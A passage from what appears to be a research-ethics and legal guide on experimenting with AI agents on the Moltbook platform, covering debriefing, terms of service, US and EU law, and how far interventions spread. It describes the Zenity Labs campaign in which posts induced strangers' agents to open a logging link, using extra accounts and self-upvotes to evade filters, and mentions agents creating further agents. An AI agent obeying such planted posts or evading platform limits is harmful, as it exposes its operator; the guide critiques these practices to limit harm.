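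The honest version also has drawbacks. If all 60 agents buy, the team loses $50 on each pair, or $3,000, though it bears that loss itself instead of passing it to strangers. The smaller sample gives a less precise estimate. If half of the agents check the seller, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Volunteers may also be more careful than other operators. And a true offer can't show whether an agent would accept forged proof, so the team would have to test that in a closed laboratory.

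### Debriefing an agent that does not remember

After deceiving people, researchers usually tell them what happened and why. Radford University's *Deception in Research* lists aims for this debriefing, including repairing the breach of consent, clearing up confusion and restoring trust between researchers and participants in general. When the deceived participant is an agent, meeting these aims means debriefing different recipients.

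Only the operator can accept an apology on behalf of someone whose consent was missing or incomplete. A useful debriefing would give the operator the false text, the time the agent read it, the agent's replies, and a way to reclaim any costs. The operator can then look for later decisions that relied on the false text.

The researcher may also need to send the agent a message to clear up confusion. If the conversation is still open, the researcher can correct the falsehood there, and the agent can take the correction into account in its next reply. Once the conversation has ended, an agent that keeps no notes has nothing left to correct, and telling a new session that someone lied to it yesterday would introduce confusion.

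Many agents fall between these cases. They forget the conversation but keep a summary, such as the $40 price for headphones, without a record of its source. An agent later told that "the offer was part of a study" may not find the summary this refers to. The researcher should tell the operator which claims to search for, and post a correction next to the original so that an agent fetching the page again reads both.

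A debriefing can also look like a scam, since a fraudster might follow a deception with an unexpected message that explains it and offers a refund. Researchers should state the facts without giving the agent instructions, and let operators claim refunds through a page on the university's website. They should never ask an agent for payment details.

Telling people that they were deceived sometimes does more harm than the deception did. Zschirnt reports that a German team chose not to inform the employers it had tested, partly because doing so could cause trouble for the employees who had made the hiring decisions. An employee who runs a company's purchasing agent could face similar trouble. The researchers can then contact the employee privately and leave the company's name out of the published results.

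Forethought suggests that a company that deceives a model in a test should save the prompts and context, in case the model has interests. The company could later compensate the system in the state in which it made its decision. A researcher on Moltbook usually has only part of this record, because the operator's instructions and the agent's notes are on someone else's computer. Collecting the rest would mean storing the operator's private conversations for the benefit of a system that may have no interests. Researchers can keep their own messages and the agent's public replies, but should collect the rest only if the operator agrees.

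## Checking the platform's terms and the law

Researchers have to check separately whether a study follows the platform's terms, whether it is legal and whether it is ethical. A study can be honest with everyone and still break the terms or a data protection law, or comply with both and still treat people badly. The terms are usually a contract between the platform and the account holder. If a researcher breaks them, the platform can close the account and perhaps sue, but a breach of contract is not normally a crime. The law applies even to conduct that the terms allow.

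A researcher who uses a spare X account to claim a second Moltbook agent, and only reads with it, may breach the platform's terms, but it is hard to name anyone this hurts. A researcher who stores a European operator's home IP address without a legal basis may break data protection law even if Moltbook has no objection. A probe agent that coaxes other agents into describing their operators' family quarrels might break no platform rule and, in some countries, no law, but it would still expose things people told their agents in confidence.

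### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta

Moltbook's January terms were a few short rules. They let each X account claim one agent and forbade abuse. According to DigitalToday, the terms also made the AI responsible for what it posted, which was odd because a program can't answer a complaint or pay damages.

Within days of buying Moltbook in March 2026, Meta replaced those rules with a long legal document. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* quotes its most prominent clause, which gives agents no legal eligibility to use the service and makes users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* adds that users are responsible for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" and regardless of intent.

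For a probe agent, the user is the research team. If the model posts something defamatory that nobody told it to write, the team can't avoid responsibility to Moltbook by blaming the model. But the clause applies only between Moltbook and its account holders, so it doesn't decide what the team owes an operator whom the probe has harmed.

The clause also shifts some of an experiment's risk onto strangers. If a researcher's post leads another person's agent to flood a submolt with spam, Moltbook can hold that agent's operator responsible and close the account. The operator may never learn why, so the team should be ready to tell Moltbook which behaviour the experiment caused.

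The March terms allow people aged 13 or older to use the platform, and younger children with parental consent. Some operators may therefore be children, so a team that recruits operators should ask their age before accepting their consent.

Moltbook kept its sign-up through X, so under a rule of one agent per account, a team that wants ten probe agents needs ten X accounts. Creating spare accounts could cause trouble with X. Pattison and colleagues report that its head of product, Nikita Bier, threatened to ban people experimenting with OpenClaw-style automation there. Colleagues could each lend the team an account, but each would then be solely responsible for an agent that somebody else controls. It is simpler to ask Moltbook in writing for permission to run a fixed number of labelled accounts.

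The January rules lasted less than seven weeks, so researchers should save a dated copy of the terms and the agents' instruction file before starting, and check both again during the study.

### Thirteen agents from Columbia University

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical study under the March terms. The Columbia University team ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week to see which settings shape an agent's behaviour. One agent kept the default settings. Four others had different personality files, four ran on different models, and four had different rules about how freely they could act and whether they kept a memory.

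A timer started a session for each agent about every 20 minutes, for a total of around 400 sessions per agent. The agents had the same checklist for every session: answer comments, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three of them and upvote whatever they found interesting. If they had followed it every time, they would have left 15,600 comments in a week. Rate limits and failed verification tests probably kept the real number lower.

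The personality file made the biggest difference to how much an agent wrote. An agent called Explainer averaged 261 words per post or comment and one called Oracle averaged 9, compared with 92 for the default agent. Changing the model produced averages from 96 to 216 words, and changing the rules produced averages from 66 to 93.

Oracle's file contained instructions to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph, and Explainer's contained instructions to explain every idea fully, so much of the spread shows only that models follow instructions about length. The team also ran just one agent per configuration, so some differences may come from the threads an agent happened to join. Two of the agents also talked to each other. Running several copies of each configuration on a replayed feed would have tested the main result more reliably, without involving anyone else's agent.

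The paper's impact statement covers four topics:

- People may mistake the agents' behaviour for human behaviour, and the team does not claim that the agents have real preferences.
- Readable configuration files help owners understand their agents, and the team tried to stop the agents from rewriting their own personalities.
- Moltbook has a one-agent-per-human policy, but agents have reportedly created further agents that can pass its verification.
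- Newsletters and other media now exist mainly for agents to read.

The statement leaves out the operators of the other agents, and the paper does not mention an ethics review or any notice to those operators. One of the thirteen agents, Contrarian, was told to find threads where everyone agreed and argue against the consensus. Another, Mirror, was supposed to make others feel deeply understood. Since people dictate some of the replies on Moltbook, either agent could have been trying to influence a person. The likely harm was small, because argument is normal on the site and Contrarian was told not to make personal attacks.

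Wilson and colleagues also don't explain how they registered thirteen accounts. Thirteen people could each have claimed one agent, or Moltbook could have agreed to an exception, so the omission isn't evidence of a breach. But other researchers can't tell which arrangement to copy. Researchers who publish this kind of experiment should report who claimed the accounts, which version of the terms applied and whether the platform gave permission.

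### American computer-access law

The main American law on unauthorised access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Courts have mostly moved away from a broad reading of the law, under which anyone who broke a website's terms would lose authorisation and a breach of contract could become a federal crime.

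*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the case closest to a behavioural experiment. Researchers wanted to create fake employers and job seekers on recruitment sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, although the sites' terms banned false profiles. A federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking those terms would not violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling.

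A year later the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*, about a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to the information, even though his purpose was improper. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes this as a "gates-up-or-down" test, in which a person either may enter a part of the computer or may not. The Court left open whether a contract alone can bar access or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

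In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting profiles anyone can see without logging in probably isn't unauthorised access. But later that year a district judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

Reading Moltbook's public pages without an account is therefore low-risk under this law. Pattison and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling, *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data*, that allowed the same kind of logged-out data collection from Meta's sites. Posting with an access key that Moltbook issued to the researcher is probably authorised too.

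The risk is much higher when researchers use somebody else's key. The database leak in Moltbook's first week exposed 1.5 million keys, according to TechRadar, and using one for research would be hard to defend. Continuing after the platform tells researchers to stop is also risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to enter Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied that ruling to AI agents before Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity.

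Researchers can overlook the fact that the other agent runs on someone else's computer. Moltbook may allow a post that tries to get agents to open a private file, but it cannot authorise anyone to access an operator's laptop. If an agent opens the file in response, it is unclear whether the researcher or the operator has "accessed" it. Written agreement from volunteer operators removes most of this doubt, so there is a legal as well as an ethical reason to ask for it.

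A platform might also sue for trespass if automated traffic burdens its servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a crawler that made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee's mass emails did not count as trespass because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. A few probe agents that keep to the published limits are unlikely to cause that kind of harm.

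### Agents on other companies' sites

A probe agent may need to visit sites other than Moltbook, for example to check a price in an online shop. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is now the leading American case on agents that visit sites against the owners' wishes.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop inside a user's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that the users' permission did not replace Amazon's, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. It held that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

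The decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, and warns of more risk for companies whose servers do.

Digital-rights groups had urged the court to read the law narrowly. EFF argued that Perplexity itself did not access Amazon's site, because users operate the tool. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to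 keep Perplexity off its site.

The ruling offers researchers little reassurance, because it protects a company that supplies an agent to somebody else. A researcher who sends out a probe agent is the user, and therefore the person who accesses the site. The Columbia agents also ran on the team's own rented server, not on customers' computers. That mattered little on Moltbook, which invites agents, but it could matter on a shopping site that bans them.

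The court also left contract claims alone. In a footnote that McCarthy quotes, it said that Amazon could still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon soon relied on those terms. In September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the product.

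Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that these conditions bind the shopper, not Meta. A researcher who opens an account is in the shopper's position, and so more exposed to a contract claim than Perplexity or Meta would be.

Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that a judge had narrowed Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. For now, the cautious course is to keep a probe agent off any site that forbids agents, or to use a copy of the page.

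### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It gives rights to an agent's operator but not to the agent. A team outside Europe may also have to comply if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU.

If an agent's owner is a person, the X handle on the agent's Moltbook profile is personal data. The agent's posts are also personal data to the extent that they reveal something about that person. Copying such a post into a database counts as processing personal data, even though the post is public.

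Internet addresses are easier to miss. If a team posts a harmless link to count how many agents open it, the team's server by default records the address each request came from. If OpenClaw runs on a home computer, that is the address of somebody's home connection. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2016), the EU's highest court held that such an address can be personal data even if only the internet provider knows the customer's name, provided the website has a realistic legal way to find out. The team can turn off address logging and give each agent's link a random code instead, but the codes are still personal data for the team as long as it keeps the list matching them to accounts.

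The team then needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Public universities often rely on a task in the public interest, and private bodies on legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the operators' interests. An operator's consent to take part in a study is separate from consent as a legal basis, even if the two forms look much the same.

Information about health, religion, ethnicity and political opinions has extra protection. One exception allows researchers to use such information if the person has "manifestly made" it public. This exception is hard to apply to agents' posts, because when an agent mentions its operator's cancer treatment on Moltbook, the operator has not obviously published anything. A team that expects such posts should filter them out before storing the data, or rely on the rules for scientific research in EU or national law.

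The GDPR makes other allowances for research. Researchers who get personal data from a source other than the person it describes must normally notify that person, but not if doing so would take disproportionate effort. They must then protect the person in other ways, such as by posting a public notice, and keep no more identifying detail than the study needs. A team that has already messaged operators on X to recruit them would struggle to argue that telling the same people about their data took too much effort.

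### The EU AI Act

The research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers only AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A probe agent that a university builds for one experiment has a reasonable claim to the exemption. An ordinary commercial assistant used in a study does not, because its maker built it for other purposes. A probe agent made from OpenClaw and a commercial model falls between these cases, so it is safer to plan as though the Act applies.

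A second exemption covers testing an AI system before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act has a special procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must submit a plan to a national authority, register the test, obtain informed consent from the people the system is tested on, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by up to six more.

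This procedure would rarely apply to research on Moltbook. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, partly to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. Measuring how other people's agents respond to a post doesn't fit that definition. But a company could well need the procedure if it let its own unreleased hiring agent interview real applicants on a live platform.

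The disclosure duties are more likely to matter, and most have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems intended to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. It probably is obvious on Moltbook, because the site presents every account as an agent. It would not have been obvious on Reddit, so a team repeating the Zurich experiment there today would face both this duty and the threat of legal action from Reddit.

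Anyone who uses AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest must also disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule would probably cover a probe agent that posts invented election news. Providers of generative systems must also mark their output in a form that machines can detect. In May 2026 lawmakers agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

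None of these rules requires a researcher to disclose that an account is part of an experiment. An "AI agent" label can satisfy the Act and still leave operators unaware that anyone is studying them.

### Whether research may break terms

The best case for breaking a platform's terms comes from audits. A company that suspects its algorithm discriminates has little reason to invite outsiders to prove it, and its terms often ban the fake accounts and automated collection that an audit would need. If researchers always obeyed the terms, the company could decide which of its faults the public learned about. Pattison and colleagues describe terms as private regulation that gives platforms almost unlimited discretion to keep agents out. Zhang and Xu add that a single restriction on automation can protect a platform's users and also protect its business from competition.

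Meta, the company behind Moltbook's terms, refused to take Amazon out of Muse, which suggests that it doesn't treat another company's terms as final. Researchers could fairly raise this if Meta objects to an audit of its own conduct, but it doesn't settle what they owe to Moltbook's operators.

The opposing view is that users also learn from the terms what to expect from one another. A rule of one agent per person helps readers judge how many people hold an opinion. If a research team secretly runs fifty agents, it misleads the operators who kept to the rule, whether or not Meta objects.

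Terms are imperfect evidence of what users expect. Few people read them, and Moltbook's operators had no say when the March document replaced the January rules. A submolt's posted rules, or its members' reactions to duplicate accounts, may be better evidence. But before dismissing a term because few people read it, a researcher should find out whether operators would object to the conduct it prohibits.

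A team considering whether to break a platform's rule should ask whom the rule protects and whom the study examines. An audit that uses fake profiles to test a recruitment site's algorithm breaks a rule in order to examine the company that wrote it. The Moltbook experiments in this field mostly examine operators and their agents, and breaking the rules would harm those same operators. The public-interest argument applies to Moltbook studies only when they examine the platform itself, for example if researchers suspect that its ranking system promotes scams. Even then, the team should first ask for permission, unless asking would let the company hide the fault, and should keep its accounts away from other users where it can.

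A team that still decides to break a term should identify the exact rule, get legal advice, and tell its institution's ethics board before the study starts. It shouldn't ask students to register accounts in their own names, because the students would then bear the contractual risk.

### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a promise not to prosecute or sue people who follow stated conditions. Most safe harbours available to researchers protect those looking for security flaws.

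Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research, which its policy defines as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The department also tells them not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites. This second instruction is useful to researchers running behavioural experiments, but it gives them no legal rights, does not bind state prosecutors and does not stop a platform from suing.

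Companies make similar promises in their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Meta's programme tells researchers not to interact with another person's account without the owner's consent. A team that posts to strangers' agents would have difficulty meeting that condition. Any team would also need Meta to confirm that the programme covers Moltbook. The condition is easier to meet if the team uses two agents of its own. One can send a hidden command to the other, and the team can report the result as a security flaw. Sending the same command to everyone on the site would be an experiment on strangers.

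In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to protect journalists and researchers who used temporary accounts or automated data collection in the public interest, but Facebook did not adopt the proposal. In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed that AI companies protect good-faith evaluation of their models from lawsuits and account bans. Such a promise from a developer would cover the model behind an agent, but not the forum where the agent posts or the computer it runs on.

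The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than Moltbook has. This right of access does not extend to experiments.

A team planning a behavioural experiment therefore has to negotiate its own protection with the platform. A useful letter would name the accounts, the dates, the kinds of post and the person who can order the team to stop. The platform would also agree in the letter not to penalise operators whose agents break a rule because of the study. The letter would not prevent operators from complaining or suing.

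## Estimating how far an intervention spreads and limiting it

Even if a platform approves a study's accounts and dates, nobody can decide in advance which agents will read a public post, copy it or act on it. Researchers therefore need to estimate the likely spread before they publish anything. A campaign on Moltbook in February 2026 shows how far a few accounts can reach in a week.

### A link that agents opened in 70 countries

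Stav Cohen and Joao Donato ran the campaign for Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security firm Zenity, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*. They write in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* that they wanted to find out how many agents were really active on the site and where those agents ran, and to show that an attacker could direct them through posts. Their posts linked to a web page that recorded each visitor's internet address.

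Spam filled Moltbook's busiest submolt, so within minutes a new post dropped out of the list that agents fetch. When the team published the same post twice, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours, then for a week after later repeats. The team then created several accounts, varied the posts to evade the duplicate filter, and used the accounts to upvote them. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them (40%) from the team, and 19 comments from other agents.

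In less than a week, the page logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Of those addresses, 468 were in the United States and 72 in Germany. Zenity Labs put the locations on a public map. Other agents began publishing their own versions of the posts.

The number of agents is less certain than the number of addresses. Several agents can share an office connection, and one agent on a laptop can appear under several addresses. People and web crawlers can also open a public link, and Zenity Labs doesn't describe any way of filtering them out. Zenity Labs reports over 1,000 agent endpoints in its summary but "hundreds" of agents in its conclusion. A Zenity product page gives lower totals for the same campaign, with just over 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests. Even by the lowest of these figures, strangers' posts led many agents to contact an outside computer.

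### The case for the campaign and the case against it

Zenity Labs defends the campaign as a responsible demonstration. The page only counted visits, whereas a criminal could have used the same posts to deliver harmful instructions and would not have published the results. The campaign also tested whether strangers' agents would follow a link on the live site, which the team's laboratory replays of the Moltbook feed could not show.

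This finding was useful, but the campaign did not measure what share of agents would open the link, because nobody knows how many saw it. The team already had evidence for its basic claim once its first handwritten post brought visitors. The automated campaign that followed made the warning more dramatic, but an operator deciding whether to restrict an agent would probably have taken fifty visits just as seriously.

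The account does not mention asking Moltbook or any operator for permission. Some agents may have been running on an employer's network, where a request to an unknown site can set off an alarm that somebody has to investigate. Operators also paid for the extra processing. If each visit took one more model call, at the token use and price assumed in the headphones example, the 1,600 visits cost them about $480 in total.

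Zenity Labs writes that it used "only intended platform capabilities". Posting and voting are ordinary functions, but the suspensions clearly showed that Moltbook did not want repeated posts. The extra accounts also broke the site's rule of one agent per person, and the team's upvotes misled other agents about how popular a post was. If the aim was to show that people could get round these limits, one spare account would have been enough.

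The address log creates a risk apart from data protection law. Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013) explain in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, a companion to *The Menlo Report*, that a list of internet addresses may be harmless in a map of a network but sensitive if it shows which computers have a particular infection. Zenity's log is closer to the second case because it lists places where agents follow links from strangers, which would be useful to a thief.

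The republished posts are the hardest part to defend. Zenity Labs can delete its own posts but not other agents' versions. If a version includes the link, agents may open it months later, and whoever owns the domain by then decides what they find. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara took over a botnet called Torpig in a similar way in 2009. They registered two domains that the infected machines were due to contact and that nobody owned yet, as Bailey and colleagues recount.

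The first few posts are therefore much easier to justify than the rest of the campaign. After the first visits, the team could have reported the weakness to Moltbook and recruited volunteers to study it further.

### Botnet research and the "no added harm" argument

Security researchers had used strangers' computers long before Moltbook existed. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied a spam-sending botnet called Storm to learn how often spam leads to a sale. Storm's infected computers, called workers, received email text and address lists through intermediate machines called proxies. The team infected eight of its own machines to act as proxies, then changed the links in the emails that passed through them so that people who clicked reached a harmless imitation of the advertised site.

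Over several weeks, 75,869 workers connected to the team's proxies, and the three spam campaigns totaled nearly 470 million emails. About 348 million of these advertised a pharmacy, and 28 led to an attempted purchase. The other two campaigns tried to trick people into installing Storm. The team replaced Storm with a harmless program that sent a short signal and closed, and 541 computers ran it.

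Neither the owners of the infected computers nor the recipients of the emails had consented to the study. The team's defence was that "we strictly reduce harm". Without the study, the same workers would have sent the same emails to the same people, because workers switch to another proxy when one fails. People who clicked were safer than they would otherwise have been, because the imitation sites did not infect computers or collect card numbers. Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008) reported this defence but predicted that some security experts would still question research that involved sending spam.

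The factual part of the argument is strong, because the team saw workers switch whenever one of its own proxies failed. The choice of staying away as the comparison is weaker. The study did no harm by that standard, but it may have done less good than it could have. Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2009), in *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research*, noted that the team had not discussed other uses of its access that might have done as much good or more, such as shortening the address lists so that fewer people received spam.

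More ambitious help has its own dangers. In 2009 the BBC programme *Click* hired a botnet, left messages on the infected computers and disabled the software that controlled them. A British law firm said this probably broke the law against computer misuse. The Torpig researchers chose not to send blank instructions that might have disabled the infected machines, because they could not foresee the consequences. A team at the University of Washington stopped part of its own research because it concluded that attackers could make the infected machines in its laboratory harm outsiders.

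A sound "no added harm" argument helps show an ethics board that a study is low-risk, but it doesn't establish consent. People can object to a stranger using their computer for research even if they end up no worse off, so the board still has to decide whether the researchers may proceed without asking them.

Zenity's campaign doesn't pass the test that *Spamalytics* largely passed. Storm's emails would have gone out anyway, but Zenity's posts and the visits to its page happened only because of Zenity. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* had already described Moltbook as "saturated with malicious content", but this supports the argument that another harmless link hardly mattered only if the new posts replaced more dangerous ones. Some may have pushed a scam out of the newest posts for a few minutes, though nobody measured this.

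A closer equivalent to *Spamalytics* would need Moltbook's help. The platform could find scam posts already circulating and replace their links with a link to a harmless page that counts visits, so agents would reach that page instead of the scam. The objection about alternatives would still apply, because Moltbook could delete the posts. It would therefore need a good reason to leave them up, such as learning which operators to warn, and should leave them up only briefly.

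### How copying multiplies a post

Researchers can make a rough estimate of how far their posts will spread from R, the average number of copies that each post prompts directly. If they publish n posts, other agents make nR copies. Those copies prompt nR² more, and so on:

n + nR + nR² + nR³ + …

When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total comes to n/(1 − R). Ten original posts lead to 20 in all if R is 0.5, and to 100 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. The copying might still stop by chance, because the site fills up, or because the platform steps in, but researchers shouldn't rely on any of these.

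The total number of posts is very sensitive to R when R is close to 1. A team that starts with ten posts and estimates R at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will expect a total of 100 posts and get 200. The copies also take time to appear. If R is 0.9 and each copy follows its source by six hours on average, only about 41 of the eventual 100 posts will exist after a day. A team that checks then may find the spread acceptable before most of it has happened.

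A small pilot can also give a misleading value of R. Suppose one post in 40 becomes popular and prompts 40 copies, while the other 39 prompt none. R is then 1, but a pilot of ten posts has a 78% chance of producing no copies. Agents may reword what they copy, so a search for the exact text will miss some versions. The team can add an unusual but harmless phrase to make copies easier to find, though agents may drop it when they paraphrase.

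Zenity Labs links to three examples of agents republishing its content but doesn't say how many copies there were, so we can't calculate R for the campaign. Other evidence from Moltbook is mixed. In Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, features of an opening post faded by half in less than one level of replies. But Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 posts from the mbc-20 token scheme on 9 February, or 96% of everything published that day. These posts followed a fixed template, and people may have used scripts to produce them, so they are weak evidence that agents copy one another spontaneously. They do show how much repeated text the site would accept.

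Bailey and colleagues compare research on self-spreading computer code with research on dangerous germs, for which American institutions have special committees and graded levels of containment. The comparison suggests that researchers should use a closed laboratory for any test of posts that ask agents to pass them on, because such a request is an attempt to raise R.

### What studies of influence have measured

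Measurements of how much Moltbook agents affect one another are mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) measured how similar posts were by using software to represent the meaning of each post as a list of numbers. Agents barely changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. Commenting on a post had no measurable effect on the commenter's later posts.

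Feng and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one, and found that agents tended to post more after this success, especially if they were popular. But timing could also explain this. Early posts had fewer rivals for votes, so an agent's most upvoted post may have come early, leaving more time for later ones. Feng and colleagues also found that later hostility was more likely in threads where an early comment was hostile. That could be because one agent provokes another, or because some topics cause arguments from the start.

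*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) recommends two ways to separate such explanations. Researchers can compare each agent with itself at different times, which controls for lasting differences between agents. They can also run simulations that vary the prompts, models, memory and rules of interaction.

These studies measured what agents write and how often they post, but not whether an agent opened a link, saved a note or gave its operator different advice. An agent can do all of these without changing its public posts. Zenity's page recorded many visits in the same month that Li and colleagues reported little influence on writing. Researchers therefore can't treat weak influence on later posts as evidence that an intervention is safe.

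### How rare harms add up

A harm that is very unlikely for any one agent becomes likely when a study reaches many. Suppose a post has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing serious trouble for each agent that reads it, for example by making the agent delete a file. If the risks are independent, the chance that 1,000 agents all escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harm is about 63%.

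A study that finds no harm does not rule out harm in a larger one. If a team reaches 1,000 agents and sees no harm, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. A study of 5,000 agents could then harm about 15 operators. When no harm has been seen, researchers can get a reasonable upper limit on the rate by dividing three by the number of cases observed.

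This rule assumes that researchers would notice every harm, which they usually can't do on Moltbook because the damage would be on somebody else's computer. If they would hear about only one case in ten, no reported harm among 1,000 agents is compatible with a harm rate of about 3%. Zenity Labs reported no damage from its campaign, but its account doesn't describe any contact with operators who could have told it about damage.

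The calculations also assume that agents fail independently. This is doubtful on Moltbook, where many agents run the same software and may use the same few models. In an extreme case, a post might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming all 1,000 agents at once and otherwise harm none. The expected number of harms would still be one, but a pilot would almost certainly find none, and the rare failure would be a disaster. Researchers should therefore test different models and settings in the laboratory instead of counting similar agents as separate tests.

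Bailey and colleagues advise researchers to have a response plan for harms they can reasonably foresee and a general contingency plan for unlikely but severe ones. On an agent platform, the response plan might cover refunds for wasted tokens, and the contingency plan might include a prepared warning to operators and a contact at Moltbook who can remove a post quickly.

### How spillover spoils the measurement

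Spillover is a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. In an ordinary experiment, researchers assume that the treatment doesn't affect the comparison group, but it often does on a platform where agents read and copy one another.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a short warning makes agents less likely to open strangers' links. Without the warning, 20% of agents open a test link, and with it 10% do. If half of the comparison group reads a copy of the warning, 15% of that group will open the link. The team will then report a drop of five percentage points, when the real effect is ten.

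Spillover can also make an effect look too large. If researchers upvote some posts, those posts may move up the feed and push others down. Suppose each upvoted post gains five comments and each post in an equally large comparison group loses five. The difference between the groups is ten comments per post, although the upvoted posts gained only five each and the site as a whole gained none. Operators who relied on this result would wrongly expect upvotes to increase total activity.

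Separate studies can also contaminate one another. Dittrich and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment inside the Storm botnet in which the researchers could see teams from other universities doing the same thing, and warn that teams that count infected machines aggressively can inflate one another's totals. Automated visitors caused a similar problem for Kanich and colleagues. About 10% of the addresses that visited their imitation pharmacy through a valid link belonged to web crawlers, but these crawlers made 87% of the page requests. On Moltbook, a team that counts visits to a link may be counting search engines, security companies and other researchers' probe agents. The team can reduce this error by filtering visitors and checking which other studies are running.

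### Keeping the spread small

The simplest precaution is to reach fewer agents. The number a study needs depends on how precise its estimate must be, and precision improves slowly as the sample grows. The table below assumes that about half of the agents respond, that they respond independently, and that each faces a 1-in-1,000 risk of harm.

| Agents reached | Margin of error on the response rate | Chance of at least one harm |
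|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 10 percentage points | 10% |
| 400 | About 5 points | 33% |
| 1,000 | About 3 points | 63% |
| 4,000 | About 1.5 points | 98% |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 narrows the margin of error from ten percentage points to three and makes a harm about six times as likely. The larger sample might be worthwhile if a decision depends on whether the rate is 50% or 55%, but it makes little sense for a study that only needs to show that many agents are vulnerable. A team can also reduce the dose by making each post weaker, for example by asking a question instead of including a link.

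Staged release means starting with very few agents and expanding only after checking the results. Bailey and colleagues note that medical trials proceed at human speed, so researchers can often spot a problem well before the end, whereas an action on a network can affect millions of devices in seconds. Staging gives researchers back some of that time. If a post harms 5% of agents, a first stage of ten has a 40% chance of revealing it, and a second stage of 100 would almost certainly do so, provided the team can detect the harm. Staging protects poorly against rare harms, because the second stage has only about a 10% chance of revealing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 agents.

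The pause between stages should be long enough for copies to appear. In the earlier example, with R at 0.9 and six hours between copies, the rate of new copies takes about five and a half days to fall by 90%. A team that moves to the next stage after one day would be adding posts while the first set was still spreading. Before starting, the team should also set a maximum number of copies, beyond which it will stop the experiment.

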